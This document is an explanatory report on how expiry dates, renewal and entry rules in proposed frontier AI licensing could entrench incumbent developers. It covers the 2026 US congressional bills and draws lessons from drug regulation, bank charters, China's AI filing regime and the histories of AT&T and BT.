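# Expiry, Renewal and Entry Rules in Frontier AI Licensing

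## What a frontier AI licence would be and where licensing stands

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation under which a company would need a government's permission before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. Governments already license banks, medicines, nuclear reactors and the use of radio spectrum. Supporters want the same for AI so that models are checked before release, rather than after they cause harm. They worry that a powerful model could help people mount cyberattacks or make weapons, or could act in ways its developer never intended. Licensing may also reduce competition, because companies that get licences early could be protected from later rivals, which would have to go through the same procedure. How much it does so depends on how long a licence lasts, what its holder must show to keep it, and how a newcomer gets one.

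A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. The frontier moves, but companies must be able to tell whether a law covers them. Many laws and bills therefore set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to perform that many.

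The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, counting the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A company counted as a "frontier developer" once it started training such a model, even if it never finished. Developers can estimate compute in advance, but it is a stand-in for capability, and a poor one when training methods improve, because a better method produces a more capable model with the same number of operations.

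### How a licence differs from other duties

A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. If the authority does nothing, the activity stays unlawful, which helps distinguish a licence from other kinds of rule. A bar that needs a liquor licence can't open until the licensing board grants one, whereas a café that only has to register with the local council can open once it has sent in its form.

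A registration rule requires an AI developer to tell the government that it exists or that it is training a large model. An audit rule requires an outsider to check the company's practices, usually while the company continues to operate. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish information such as test results or a safety framework, which is its written account of the dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. A company can be penalised for breaking any of these rules, but one that complies never has to wait for approval.

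Most of the frontier AI laws that American states have passed are of this lighter sort. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Trahan's July bill was similar, with registration, transparency reports and a yearly audit. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power attached. Using an emergency power can be drastic for a company, but the developer is free to release a model unless the government acts to stop it.

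Compulsory testing can resemble a licence without being one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework centred on a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

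Under a true licence, by contrast, a shortage of testers would delay the model's release. The delay is a nuisance for a company that already has another model on sale, but a newcomer with nothing on sale may run out of money. Two schemes with the same tests and testers can therefore affect new firms very differently, depending on whether a company may release its model while its application is unanswered.

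### The three things that can end

A permission can attach to a company or to a product. Under British medicines regulation, a drug maker holds a manufacturer's licence and needs a separate marketing authorisation for each medicine it sells. The AI equivalents are a developer licence, which a company would need to train or release any frontier model, and a model approval, which would cover the release or use of one model. The licence, the approval and the law that creates them could each have an end date, and the consequences of expiry would be quite different for each.

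Suppose Congress passed a licensing law in 2028 with a sunset clause, which would end the whole scheme in 2035 unless Congress acted again. If Congress did nothing, nobody would need a licence after that, which would remove both the barrier to newcomers and the safety check.

Licence expiry would occur if, say, a company's four-year developer licence under this law ran out in 2032. The law would stay in force and everyone else would still need a licence, but this company would have to renew its own or stop. The company might also have a one-year approval for a single model. When that approval lapsed, the company could keep its licence and go on building new models, but it would have to get the old one approved again or withdraw it. People use "sunset" loosely for all of these, so a politician who promises that frontier licences will sunset might mean that regulation will end in seven years,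 or that regulators will review each company every four years.

An expiry date may also have less effect than it seems to, because regulators often apply a renewal presumption, a rule or habit of returning an expiring licence to its holder unless someone shows a reason not to. For a rival, a four-year licence that the regulator renews as a matter of course is not very different from a permanent one. A regulator can also end a licence early by revoking it if the holder breaks the rules, but revocation does not make room for rivals when the holder has complied.

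An incumbent is a firm that already holds a licence, or that led the market when licensing began. An entrant is a firm seeking its first licence or its first model approval. Entrenchment means that an incumbent keeps its position because of the licensing rules rather than because its product is better. For example, two companies might have equally good models for hospital use, but one is approved and the other faces an eighteen-month queue. If hospitals sign five-year contracts with the approved company because it can sell to them now, that company is entrenched, even if the queue exists for good safety reasons. If the hospitals had tried both models and preferred the approved one, the same market share would not be evidence of entrenchment.

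Besides setting end dates, a legislature can make entry easier for new developers. A tiered threshold puts the heavier duties only on developers above a set level of compute, revenue, spending or capability. A provisional licence would let an entrant operate within limits, for a fixed time, before it meets every requirement. Abbreviated approval lets an applicant rely on evidence that the regulator has already accepted for an earlier product instead of producing it again.

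### The calls for licensing in 2023

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet safety standards. He also said the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-source projects. The first prominent proposal therefore already included a threshold and a way for a licence to end, although revocation would not affect an incumbent that kept meeting the standards.

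A fuller version followed in July, when Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting to show regulators what companies were doing, and ways to secure compliance. Licensing was one of those ways, an option for the riskiest activities if lighter measures fell short. They distinguished a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy one. The group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also acknowledged that licensing could hold back innovation and help established firms. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, released a legislative framework with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

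Some critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI, which was asking for licensing, would be among the first to hold a licence and could afford the lawyers. This is a reason for suspicion but a weak argument against licensing, because a company can favour a good rule for selfish reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more substantial case in June 2023. They argued that licensing would not work, because the cost of training a capable model would keep falling and more and more people would be able to do it. Meanwhile, they said, licensing would concentrate the industry in a few firms whose models everyone else would depend on. In July the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that limiting access to the strongest models would concentrate power in whoever still had access, which he considered a danger in itself.

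These objections do not all have the same remedy. No choice of licence term will fix a licensing system that cannot be enforced. But if the fear is concentration, the terms on which licences begin and end need attention, and neither side said much about them in 2023.

For some time afterwards, licensing was one of several policy options. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, explains in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the bill would require a detailed recommendation to Congress within 360 days on how to oversee advanced AI. The recommendation could include licensing, standards, certification, monitoring or a new agency.

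### The position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute that requires a licence for a frontier model, but in practice it has something close to a licensing requirement. An executive order of June 2026 set up federal reviews of new frontier models. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes these reviews as voluntary. In December, the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The export controls on Anthropic's models and the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both in 2026, are also part of this informal control over frontier models.

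An informal system like this suits a government in a hurry, but nobody can apply to it in the ordinary sense or know when a clearance runs out. LawAI, a legal research institute, made a related complaint about one federal decision against an AI company. It argued that even if the decision was justified, officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. It wanted legislation as soon as possible. Entrants perhaps have more reason than incumbents to want legislation, since a large developer that deals with federal officials every week can find out what they expect without a published procedure.

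Congress now has three serious proposals before it, none of which has become law. Trahan's began as a draft with the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. It has since gone through several versions. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service.

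As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on what a developer must have before release and who does the testing.

| Bill | Condition on release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model can be released | Independent verification organisations |
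| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Government-set safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised version) | No binding federal safety standards; the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |

Only MONITOR is plainly a licensing bill. It would license the model rather than the company, so its permission is a model approval. Schiff had taken a slightly different approach in September, when he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard, and that the law should require every company to have them.

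SAFE is harder to classify. Hashim and colleagues describe the Commerce Secretary's power under the bill as a power to block, which is a veto, so the government would have to act first. Yet they judge SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and in some respects it reaches further than a licence to release would. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff, as well as before public release. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The effect on entrants would depend on how the limit was worded. A cap on the rate of growth, applied equally to everyone, could stop a company that is behind from catching up, because it has to improve faster than the leader, while a cap on the level of capability would let it catch up.

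SAFE's sponsors say the bill would also limit the government. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises due process and describes the emergency authority as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues note that emergency orders would be available almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

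The choice of tester also affects new firms. If governments do the testing, they need enough evaluators to serve new companies as well as the few they already work with. Independent organisations could expand with demand, but if developers have to pay them, the fee will burden a small company more than a large one.

Hashim and colleagues do not report whether a MONITOR approval would run for a fixed term, how a developer would renew it, or whether small developers would get any relief, nor do they give these details for SAFE. A news summary can easily omit such provisions, so the bills may still contain them. For MONITOR, the length of the term may matter less than how much earlier testing a developer can reuse. Developers often replace their leading models, in some cases within months, and each new model would need its own approval well before a term of several years ran out on the old one.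 An incumbent would therefore return to the regulator regularly whatever the term, and its advantage over an entrant would depend on how much of its earlier testing the regulator accepted again.

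## Why a licence can protect the firms that already hold one

The case that licensing protects incumbents rests on four claims: compliance costs weigh more on small firms, regulators approve familiar applicants sooner, established firms help write the standards, and new firms would enter the market if no licence were required. If new firms would stay out anyway, for example because training a frontier model costs too much, the licence isn't what keeps them out, though it may still be an expensive nuisance.

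### What compliance costs a small firm

Suppose an AI licence costs every applicant $20 million in tests, security work, lawyers and staff to deal with the regulator. This is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same however large the firm is. It takes half a percent of the yearly budget of a developer with $4 billion, but 20 percent for one with $100 million, possibly before that developer has sold anything. A larger firm can also spread the cost over more customers. The licence costs 20 cents per customer for a firm with 100 million customers and $20 per customer for a firm with one million.

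The best-known evidence comes from medicines. In 1962 Congress began to require American drug makers to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) affected firms with research budgets of different sizes. Drug research might have slowed for purely scientific reasons, so Thomas used productivity trends in the United Kingdom as a comparison. Smaller American firms suffered "devastating" falls in research productivity. The largest firms' productivity fell only a little, and they apparently gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than the rules cost them.

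That is worse for competition than an uneven burden, because it gives the biggest firms a reason to want the rule. But not all of the fall in research productivity was a loss, since some of the drugs that small firms stopped producing presumably didn't work, and the law was meant to keep those off the market. Britain also tightened its drug rules in the 1960s, so the comparison is imperfect.

The cost of an AI licence depends on what the regulator asks for. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the main expense of approval regulation is the experiments that come before the decision. A careful developer would run some of those tests anyway, so the licence adds only the cost of the rest. If the regulator accepts the tests that good developers already run, the $20 million in the example could shrink to very little.

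### Why regulators approve familiar firms sooner

A regulator can favour established firms without meaning to. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed how in *Protection without Capture* (2004), which mathematically models a regulator deciding when to stop examining a drug and approve it. Approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation, and recalling the drug does not undo the damage, so waiting for more evidence always has some value. Patients who want the drug press for earlier approval. The regulator approves the drug once its estimate of the danger has fallen far enough, and the less certain it is of that estimate, the further the estimate has to fall.

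Part of a drug's danger comes from the firm that makes it, for instance through poor quality control. The regulator already knows more about this part if the firm has applied many times. In Carpenter's model, the uncertainty that remains after *t* months of review is 1/(1/*s* + *t*/σ²), where *s* is the initial uncertainty and σ² measures how noisy the test results are. Suppose the uncertainty starts at 1 for a familiar firm's drug and 2 for an unknown firm's drug, and σ² is 6. The regulator then needs 18 months to reduce the uncertainty to 0.25 for the familiar firm's drug and 21 months for the unknown firm's.

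The numbers are invented, and the regulator in the full model does not end its review at a fixed level of uncertainty, but the effect is in the same direction, and two equally safe drugs still wait for different lengths of time. Carpenter also found that a familiar firm with a somewhat bad safety record can still get approval faster than a firm with no record.

The model also predicts what Carpenter calls early entrant protection, in which the first products for a given use get quicker approval than later ones. Patients with no treatment press hard for a drug. Once they have one that works tolerably well, they press less for the next one, even if it is better. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of AZT, the AIDS drug that the FDA approved in 1987. Political pressure for AIDS drugs then waned, and later treatments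 took longer to win approval, at least until 1992, although some were arguably better.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) supported the prediction with data on 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. The more drugs had already entered the market for a disease, the longer the next one waited for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review. Differences between diseases explained the pattern much better than differences between firms did, which fits patient pressure better than favours to particular companies.

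The 2004 working paper focused on firm size and covered 766 drugs from 1979 to 2000. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40 percent of applications from the largest firms but only 15 percent of those from small firms. Carpenter and colleagues attributed 30 to 55 percent of the large firms' advantage to familiarity. They also tested for political influence, using lobbying budgets, firm age and whether the firm was American, and found no consistent evidence of it. Their lobbying data covered only 1997 and 1998, so this test was weaker than the one for familiarity.

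Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA spent 34 percent longer in review than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. The longer review discourages poorer firms from being pioneers, though newcomers might benefit from letting another firm go first. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, describing Stern's work, reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers.

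Either pattern could appear in AI. A regulator might take a long time to examine the first model that runs a laboratory unsupervised, then reuse what it learned. Or hospitals and ministries might lose interest in further approvals once they had three models that met their needs. The advantage of familiarity seems more likely to carry over to AI, especially if incumbents have to apply again for every new model. But the regulator learns most about a firm from its first few applications, so an entrant's disadvantage is largest the first time it applies.

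### Who writes the standards

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. A few large firms each have a great deal at stake and can organise easily, while their customers each lose a little and mostly don't notice. His argument became known as capture theory.

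Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's real purpose from who gains by it, rather than from its announced purpose. Carpenter wrote his 2004 article partly as a reply. If a neutral regulator would also approve big firms faster, then big firms' success doesn't prove capture. The right remedy depends on the cause, because stricter limits on lobbying would not help an applicant whose only problem is that the regulator is unfamiliar with it.

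Firms can also come to like a rule they once resisted. Carpenter quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi on the American limit for cotton dust in factories. Large firms stopped calling for changes to the limit once they had paid for the equipment to meet it, and Viscusi presumed this was because newcomers would have to pay the same capital costs. An AI developer that has spent two years building a compliance department might likewise prefer to keep the licensing law as it is when it comes up for revision.

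In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to licensing partly because of industry concentration. They wrote that the lobbying for licences could itself count as regulatory capture. They also expected licensed companies to gain power over later policy, because those companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who knew little about what AI can do.

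Lawmakers rely on the companies for expertise, which the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* also criticises. They probably cannot avoid this entirely, because a few firms hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. A standard written without the firms' help might require tests that measure nothing useful. But a developer asked to suggest a test will naturally suggest one it already runs on its own system. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a rival with a different design then has to do extra work to pass.

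From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that broadcast licences once carried expectations about fairness, competition and diversity of voices, which the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop. By his account, the licences ended up protecting their holders' business interests. But the airwaves are an unusual case, because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so each licence shuts someone else out. With AI, a government could license every developer that meets the standard.

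### Whether new firms would come without the licence

A licence reduces competition only if other firms would otherwise have entered, and there is no record of companies that were never founded. American banking offers a partial test, because a new bank needs a charter, which is a licence to operate. New banks almost disappeared after the 2008 financial crisis.

From 1976 to 2009, more than 130 new US banks opened in an average year. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in all. Some in the industry blamed the drop on regulators, who had tightened the rules. In 2009, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation began requiring new banks to keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three.

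Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, estimated how much of the fall in new banks the rules could explain. Using data on American counties from 1976 to 2013, they estimated how bank openings depended on interest rates, income, population and other conditions. They then predicted how many banks would have opened after the crisis if the rules had not changed, and found that at least 75 percent of the fall would have happened anyway.

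Low interest rates were a large part of the reason. An old bank still earns money from loans it made when rates were higher, but a new one depends on what it can earn today. The correlation between new banks' interest margins and the Federal Reserve's main rate was 0.92, against 0.27 for large established banks. Existing banks also cut back sharply on expanding into new areas, even though the longer probation for new banks did not affect them. Adams and Gramlich did not conclude that regulation caused the other 25 percent, because the new rules and the weak economy arrived together and they could not reliably separate the effect of the rules.

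New banks did not return when interest rates rose, which suggests that low rates were not the main obstacle. The Federal Reserve took its rate above 5 percent in 2023, yet *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) counted an average of fewer than seven new banks a year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006. In the paper's new model, fitted to data from 1960 to 2023, technology had the largest effect. A big bank can now serve a small town through a phone app without opening a branch there, which leaves less room for a new local bank.

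Regulation also mattered in their results, but loosening it would not bring the number of new banks back to its old level. Their model predicts 16 new banks a year under the conditions of 2023, when nine opened. Lowering both a new bank's starting capital and the general volume of regulation by one standard deviation would add about 13 a year in their main calculation, though their conclusion says five or six. The technology finding needs some caution because Jones and colleagues measured technology by national investment in computers and software. That investment has grown enormously since 1960, and a regression can't easily separate its effect from that of other things that grew over the same decades, including banking rules.

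Since 2025 regulators have tried to attract new banks, which gives a rough check on the statistics. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) grants federal charters, and its head, Jonathan Gould, says in an OCC statement (2026) that he wants to reverse the decline. The table compares the applications and approvals in the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) with the number of banks that opened under any charter, state or federal. The openings for 2024 and 2025 come from American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?*, and the one for 2026 comes from Reosti's *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens* (2026).

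| Year | Federal charter applications | Federal charters approved | New banks opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| 2026 | 22 (to 5 August) | 14 (to 5 August) | 7 (to mid-September) |

The jump in applications suggests that the regulators' attitude had been holding some people back. Openings lag behind approvals, so more should follow. Even so, the seven openings are fewer than the 15 that American Banker's *Florida de novo group set to exit the starting blocks* reports for 2022, and in the late 1990s the OCC alone approved around 100 banks a year. Not all of the newcomers are small. Erebor Bank, which opened in February 2026 to serve technology companies, had $1.7 billion in assets by the end of March, and BauerFinancial's *De Novo Banks Gain Momentum—But Not All Are Community Banks* lists Ford, General Motors and Stellantis among the companies with provisional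 approval for deposit insurance.

Research on medical devices gives more support to the idea that lighter rules bring in small firms. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary of work by the economist Parker Rogers, reports that deregulation helped small companies and those with less regulatory experience. The difference may be because a simple device costs much less to launch than a bank, so the cost of approval is a larger share of the total.

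### Chips, capital and economies of scale in AI

Frontier AI looks more like banking than like simple medical devices. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour cost an illustrative $3, the run would cost about $83 million, excluding salaries, data, failed experiments and the chips needed to serve customers. Investors who would pay for all of that would probably pay $20 million for a licence too. A long wait for the licence could hurt a company with nothing yet on sale more than the fee would.

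AI also has economies of scale even without a licence. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy* that a model is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Zhang and Zhang (2026) add in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* that a better model attracts more users, whose feedback helps the developer improve it further. In their mathematical model, if a developer learns from this data faster than the data goes out of date, one firm ends up with the market even when there are no barriers to entry.

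Leaders are vulnerable in the same model because customers pay for how good a product is compared with its rivals, so a leader that pauses soon loses value. These results come from theory and simulation, so they show what could happen rather than what has happened. But they mean that an AI market with two or three firms would not by itself be evidence that licensing had entrenched them.

The licence matters more just behind the frontier, where training is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model above a fixed level of capability, and training a model to that level costs $83 million when the law passes. If better methods and chips cut that cost to a tenth, training costs $8.3 million while the licence still costs $20 million. Many more companies could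 then afford to train such a model, and the licence would be their largest obstacle. So even if the licence keeps no companies out when the law passes, it could do so a few years later.

### China's registration system

China has had a permission system for generative AI since August 2023, when its interim measures took effect. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Chinese term for this procedure means "filing", but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like a licence.

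By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. It registered the first group in August 2023. That group included products from Baidu and ByteDance, two of the country's largest internet companies, but also from start-ups such as Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, which was then less than five months old.

This is good evidence that a permission requirement doesn't have to keep new firms out, but weaker evidence about a frontier licence. The Chinese review concentrates on content and training data, which a start-up can deal with in months, and it does not cover models a company uses only internally. The government also wanted a large domestic industry. Many of the 302 services are narrow products, and a company can register more than one, so the number of firms able to build a leading model is far smaller. The list also omits anyone who gave up before registering.

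### How approval could help entrants, and the case for having few of them

Approval might even help an unknown company. A hospital choosing between a famous developer and a firm of thirty people will tend to choose the famous one, because it has no good way to check the smaller firm. If a regulator has tested both models, the small firm's lack of reputation matters less. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared European and American rules for medical devices and found patterns that fit this idea, in that buyers learned something valuable from the stricter American requirements. They also recognise that testing makes entry slower and more expensive.

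How far this would apply to AI depends on what the regulator tests. Proposals for frontier licensing focus on catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. A certificate that a model won't help anyone make a pathogen is useful, but a hospital couldn't use it to judge whether the model gets drug doses right.

Some people would accept less competition for the sake of safety. With fewer developers, inspectors have fewer laboratories to watch, and thieves have fewer sets of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to steal. Each developer may also feel less pressure to cut testing short to beat a rival. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work only where the number of firms is manageable, because the regulator has to know who they are and see what they are doing, though they say this is unproven. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, warn that when thousands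 of applications run on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them.

Both could be right, since theft and shared flaws are different problems. But believing that five developers are safer than fifty is no reason to want the same five forever. A government could cap the number of licences and still let a better newcomer replace a weaker holder, as long as licences expire and holders must compete to renew them.

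## How long licensed incumbents have kept their position

Licensed incumbents have often kept their position for a decade or more, and in some industries for much longer. The licence was seldom the only reason and was sometimes a minor one, so we can infer little about AI from these durations until we know what caused them. The durations also depend on what we count as keeping a position.

### Four measures of duration

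The simplest measure is years of legal exclusivity, the period during which the law keeps rivals out. This period is easy to look up, but rivals may enter long after it ends, or before. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Drug Patent and Exclusivity Study available*, which describes the office's study of 25 drug approvals, notes that some generic copies went on sale before all the listed patents had expired.

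Another measure is the number of years until an incumbent's market share halves. This is closer to what matters to a rival, but a large share does not prove that a firm is entrenched. The *Strategic Review of Telecommunications Phase 1 consultation document*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, points out that the threat of entry can restrain a firm that has no large rival yet.

The renewal rate is the proportion of expiring licences that the regulator renews. For American nuclear reactors, it has been close to 100 percent. A rate that high might mean that the regulator never refuses anyone, that every applicant deserved renewal, or that weak licensees closed before they had to apply.

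Finally, counting entrants tends to make a market look more open than it is. The United States had 621 companies with their own long-distance telephone customers in December 1996, up from 223 nine years earlier (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner, 1998, *Long Distance Market Shares*). But 576 of the 621 each had less than 0.05 percent of the country's lines, and together they had under 3 percent.

### Calculating a half-life

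Market shares rarely halve exactly when the data end, so comparing industries takes a little arithmetic. If a firm's share falls from *s0* to *s1* in *t* years, its half-life is:

*t* × ln 2 / ln(*s0*/*s1*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds if the share falls by the same proportion every year. The yearly rate of decline is then ln(*s0*/*s1*)/*t*, and dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by that rate gives the time to halve.

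Suppose a firm's market share falls from 80 percent to 60 percent in ten years. If the share keeps falling at the same proportional rate, its half-life is 10 × 0.693 / ln(80/60), or about 24 years. If it instead loses two percentage points every year, it halves in 20 years. Neither figure is a forecast. If the rules change or a new technology arrives, the old rate of decline may stop being useful, as it did in Britain.

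### AT&T before and after the break-up

AT&T dominated American telephony for about 70 years. In December 1913 it settled an antitrust dispute by promising to connect independent local companies to its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors without the government's permission. The settlement left it with the only national long-distance network. From 1934 a company needed a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to build an interstate line, and for decades the FCC saw little need for a second network. In 1969 the FCC let MCI, a small company, build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies under a settlement on 1 January 1984.

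The certificate rule can't explain all 70 years, because AT&T was already dominant when the rule took effect. Before microwave radio, a rival would also have had to string wires across the continent.

After the break-up, AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90.1 percent in 1984 to 51.8 percent in 1995, according to FCC records reported by Zolnierek and colleagues. That decline implies a half-life of 13.8 years (11 × 0.693 / ln(90.1/51.8)). The share actually halved slightly sooner, reaching 44.5 percent in 1997.

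If the market includes the long-distance calls that local telephone companies sold, AT&T's share fell from 68.3 percent in 1984 to 40.0 percent in 1997. Its share then has a half-life of 16.8 years, compared with 12.8 years in the narrower market over the same period.

AT&T did not shrink as it lost this market share. Its revenue rose from $34.9 billion in 1984 to $39.5 billion in 1997, and about 100 million lines used AT&T for ordinary long-distance calls at the end of 1996, roughly as many as in 1987. Its rivals took nearly all the market's growth. Households were slow to leave, and AT&T still had 67 percent of residential lines in a 1997 survey of telephone bills.

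The FCC had stopped keeping competitors out by 1984, so licensing explains little of how AT&T kept its position after that. Some regulation now worked against the company. Local networks had to offer "equal access", which let customers choose MCI once and then dial without entering a code before each call. The FCC also restricted AT&T's pricing.

Shepherd and Graniere (1990) argued that these price restraints had significantly sped up AT&T's decline by preventing it from freely matching or undercutting its rivals. Shepherd expected the decline to slow or reverse as the FCC lifted the restraints. It did slow between 1990 and 1993, when AT&T's share had a half-life of 18.5 years, but between 1993 and 1997 the half-life was only 10.4 years. From 1990 to 1997 overall, AT&T lost share at almost exactly the same rate as between 1984 and 1990. Perhaps the restraints had mattered less than Shepherd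 thought, or the rivals had by then grown strong enough to do without them.

### BT after privatisation

Britain privatised BT in 1984 with its local and long-distance networks still in one company. It also used licensing to hold back nearly everyone else. In November 1983 the government had given BT and Mercury, a new company backed by Cable & Wireless, a seven-year duopoly in fixed networks. According to Ofcom, the reasoning was that BT had the whole market and several small challengers might all be too weak to compete with it, while a single challenger would have time to grow. By 1991 Mercury had 3 percent of the market.

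The government ended the duopoly that year, and cable companies and other network builders soon entered. BT still had 83 percent of lines in December 1997. Its share should have dropped quickly if the licensing rule had been BT's main protection. A fall from 100 to 83 percent in 13 years gives a half-life of 48 years.

Most rivals lacked a wire into the customer's home. By 2003 cable networks reached about 55 percent of the population, and cable companies had won over a third of the market in their areas. Elsewhere, most households and smaller businesses still had no choice but BT's line. BT's network was a sunk cost, while a rival would have to spend new money to compete. The government could remove the licensing barrier with a decision, but rivals would still have to dig up streets to lay their own lines.

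BT's share fell faster once it had to open its network. Oftel, the regulator before Ofcom, had refused to require equal access in 1996 because it wanted rivals to build their own networks. European rules forced a change in 2000, and in 2002 Oftel told BT to rent out whole lines at wholesale prices. Comms Business' *Ofcom Report Charts BT's Decline* reports that BT's share of revenue from calls and lines dropped below 60 percent for the first time in early 2008. Ofcom's *Telecommunications Market Data Tables* put it at 50.1 percent for 2010. Counting from 100 percent in 1984, the share took 26 years to halve, much less than the 48 years the early data suggested. People were also moving to mobile phones and the internet during those years, so the access rules were not the only cause.

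BT's twenty-six years is twice as long as AT&T took, but the comparison is slightly unfair to Britain because BT's figure includes local lines, while AT&T's covers only long distance, where building a rival network was easier. Comparing revenue from calls alone is somewhat fairer, though BT's figure still includes local calls. Tech Monitor reports that BT still had 88 percent of call revenue in 1993–94, when AT&T's share of long-distance revenue had fallen to about 58 percent.

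The OECD's *Regulatory Reform in the Telecommunications Industry* (2002) found that, 19 years after competition began in the British market, the authorities had declared only international calls on the busiest routes fully competitive. It could not determine whether regulation, the competitors or the policy itself had failed.

BT's share of fixed voice revenue fell from 44.1 percent in 2015 (Ofcom, *Telecommunications market data tables Q4 2015*, 2016) to 41.1 percent in the third quarter of 2019 (Ofcom, *Telecommunications Market Data Update Q3 2019*). But Ofcom's *Telecommunications Market Data Update Q1 2026* (2026) gives 50.2 percent for 2024. Ofcom sometimes revises its methods, which may account for part of the rise. BT's share of lines kept falling, from 38.6 percent in 2015 to 33.4 percent in 2024. The whole market shrank from £8.4 billion to £4.8 billion over the same period, so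 BT's larger share brought in less revenue.

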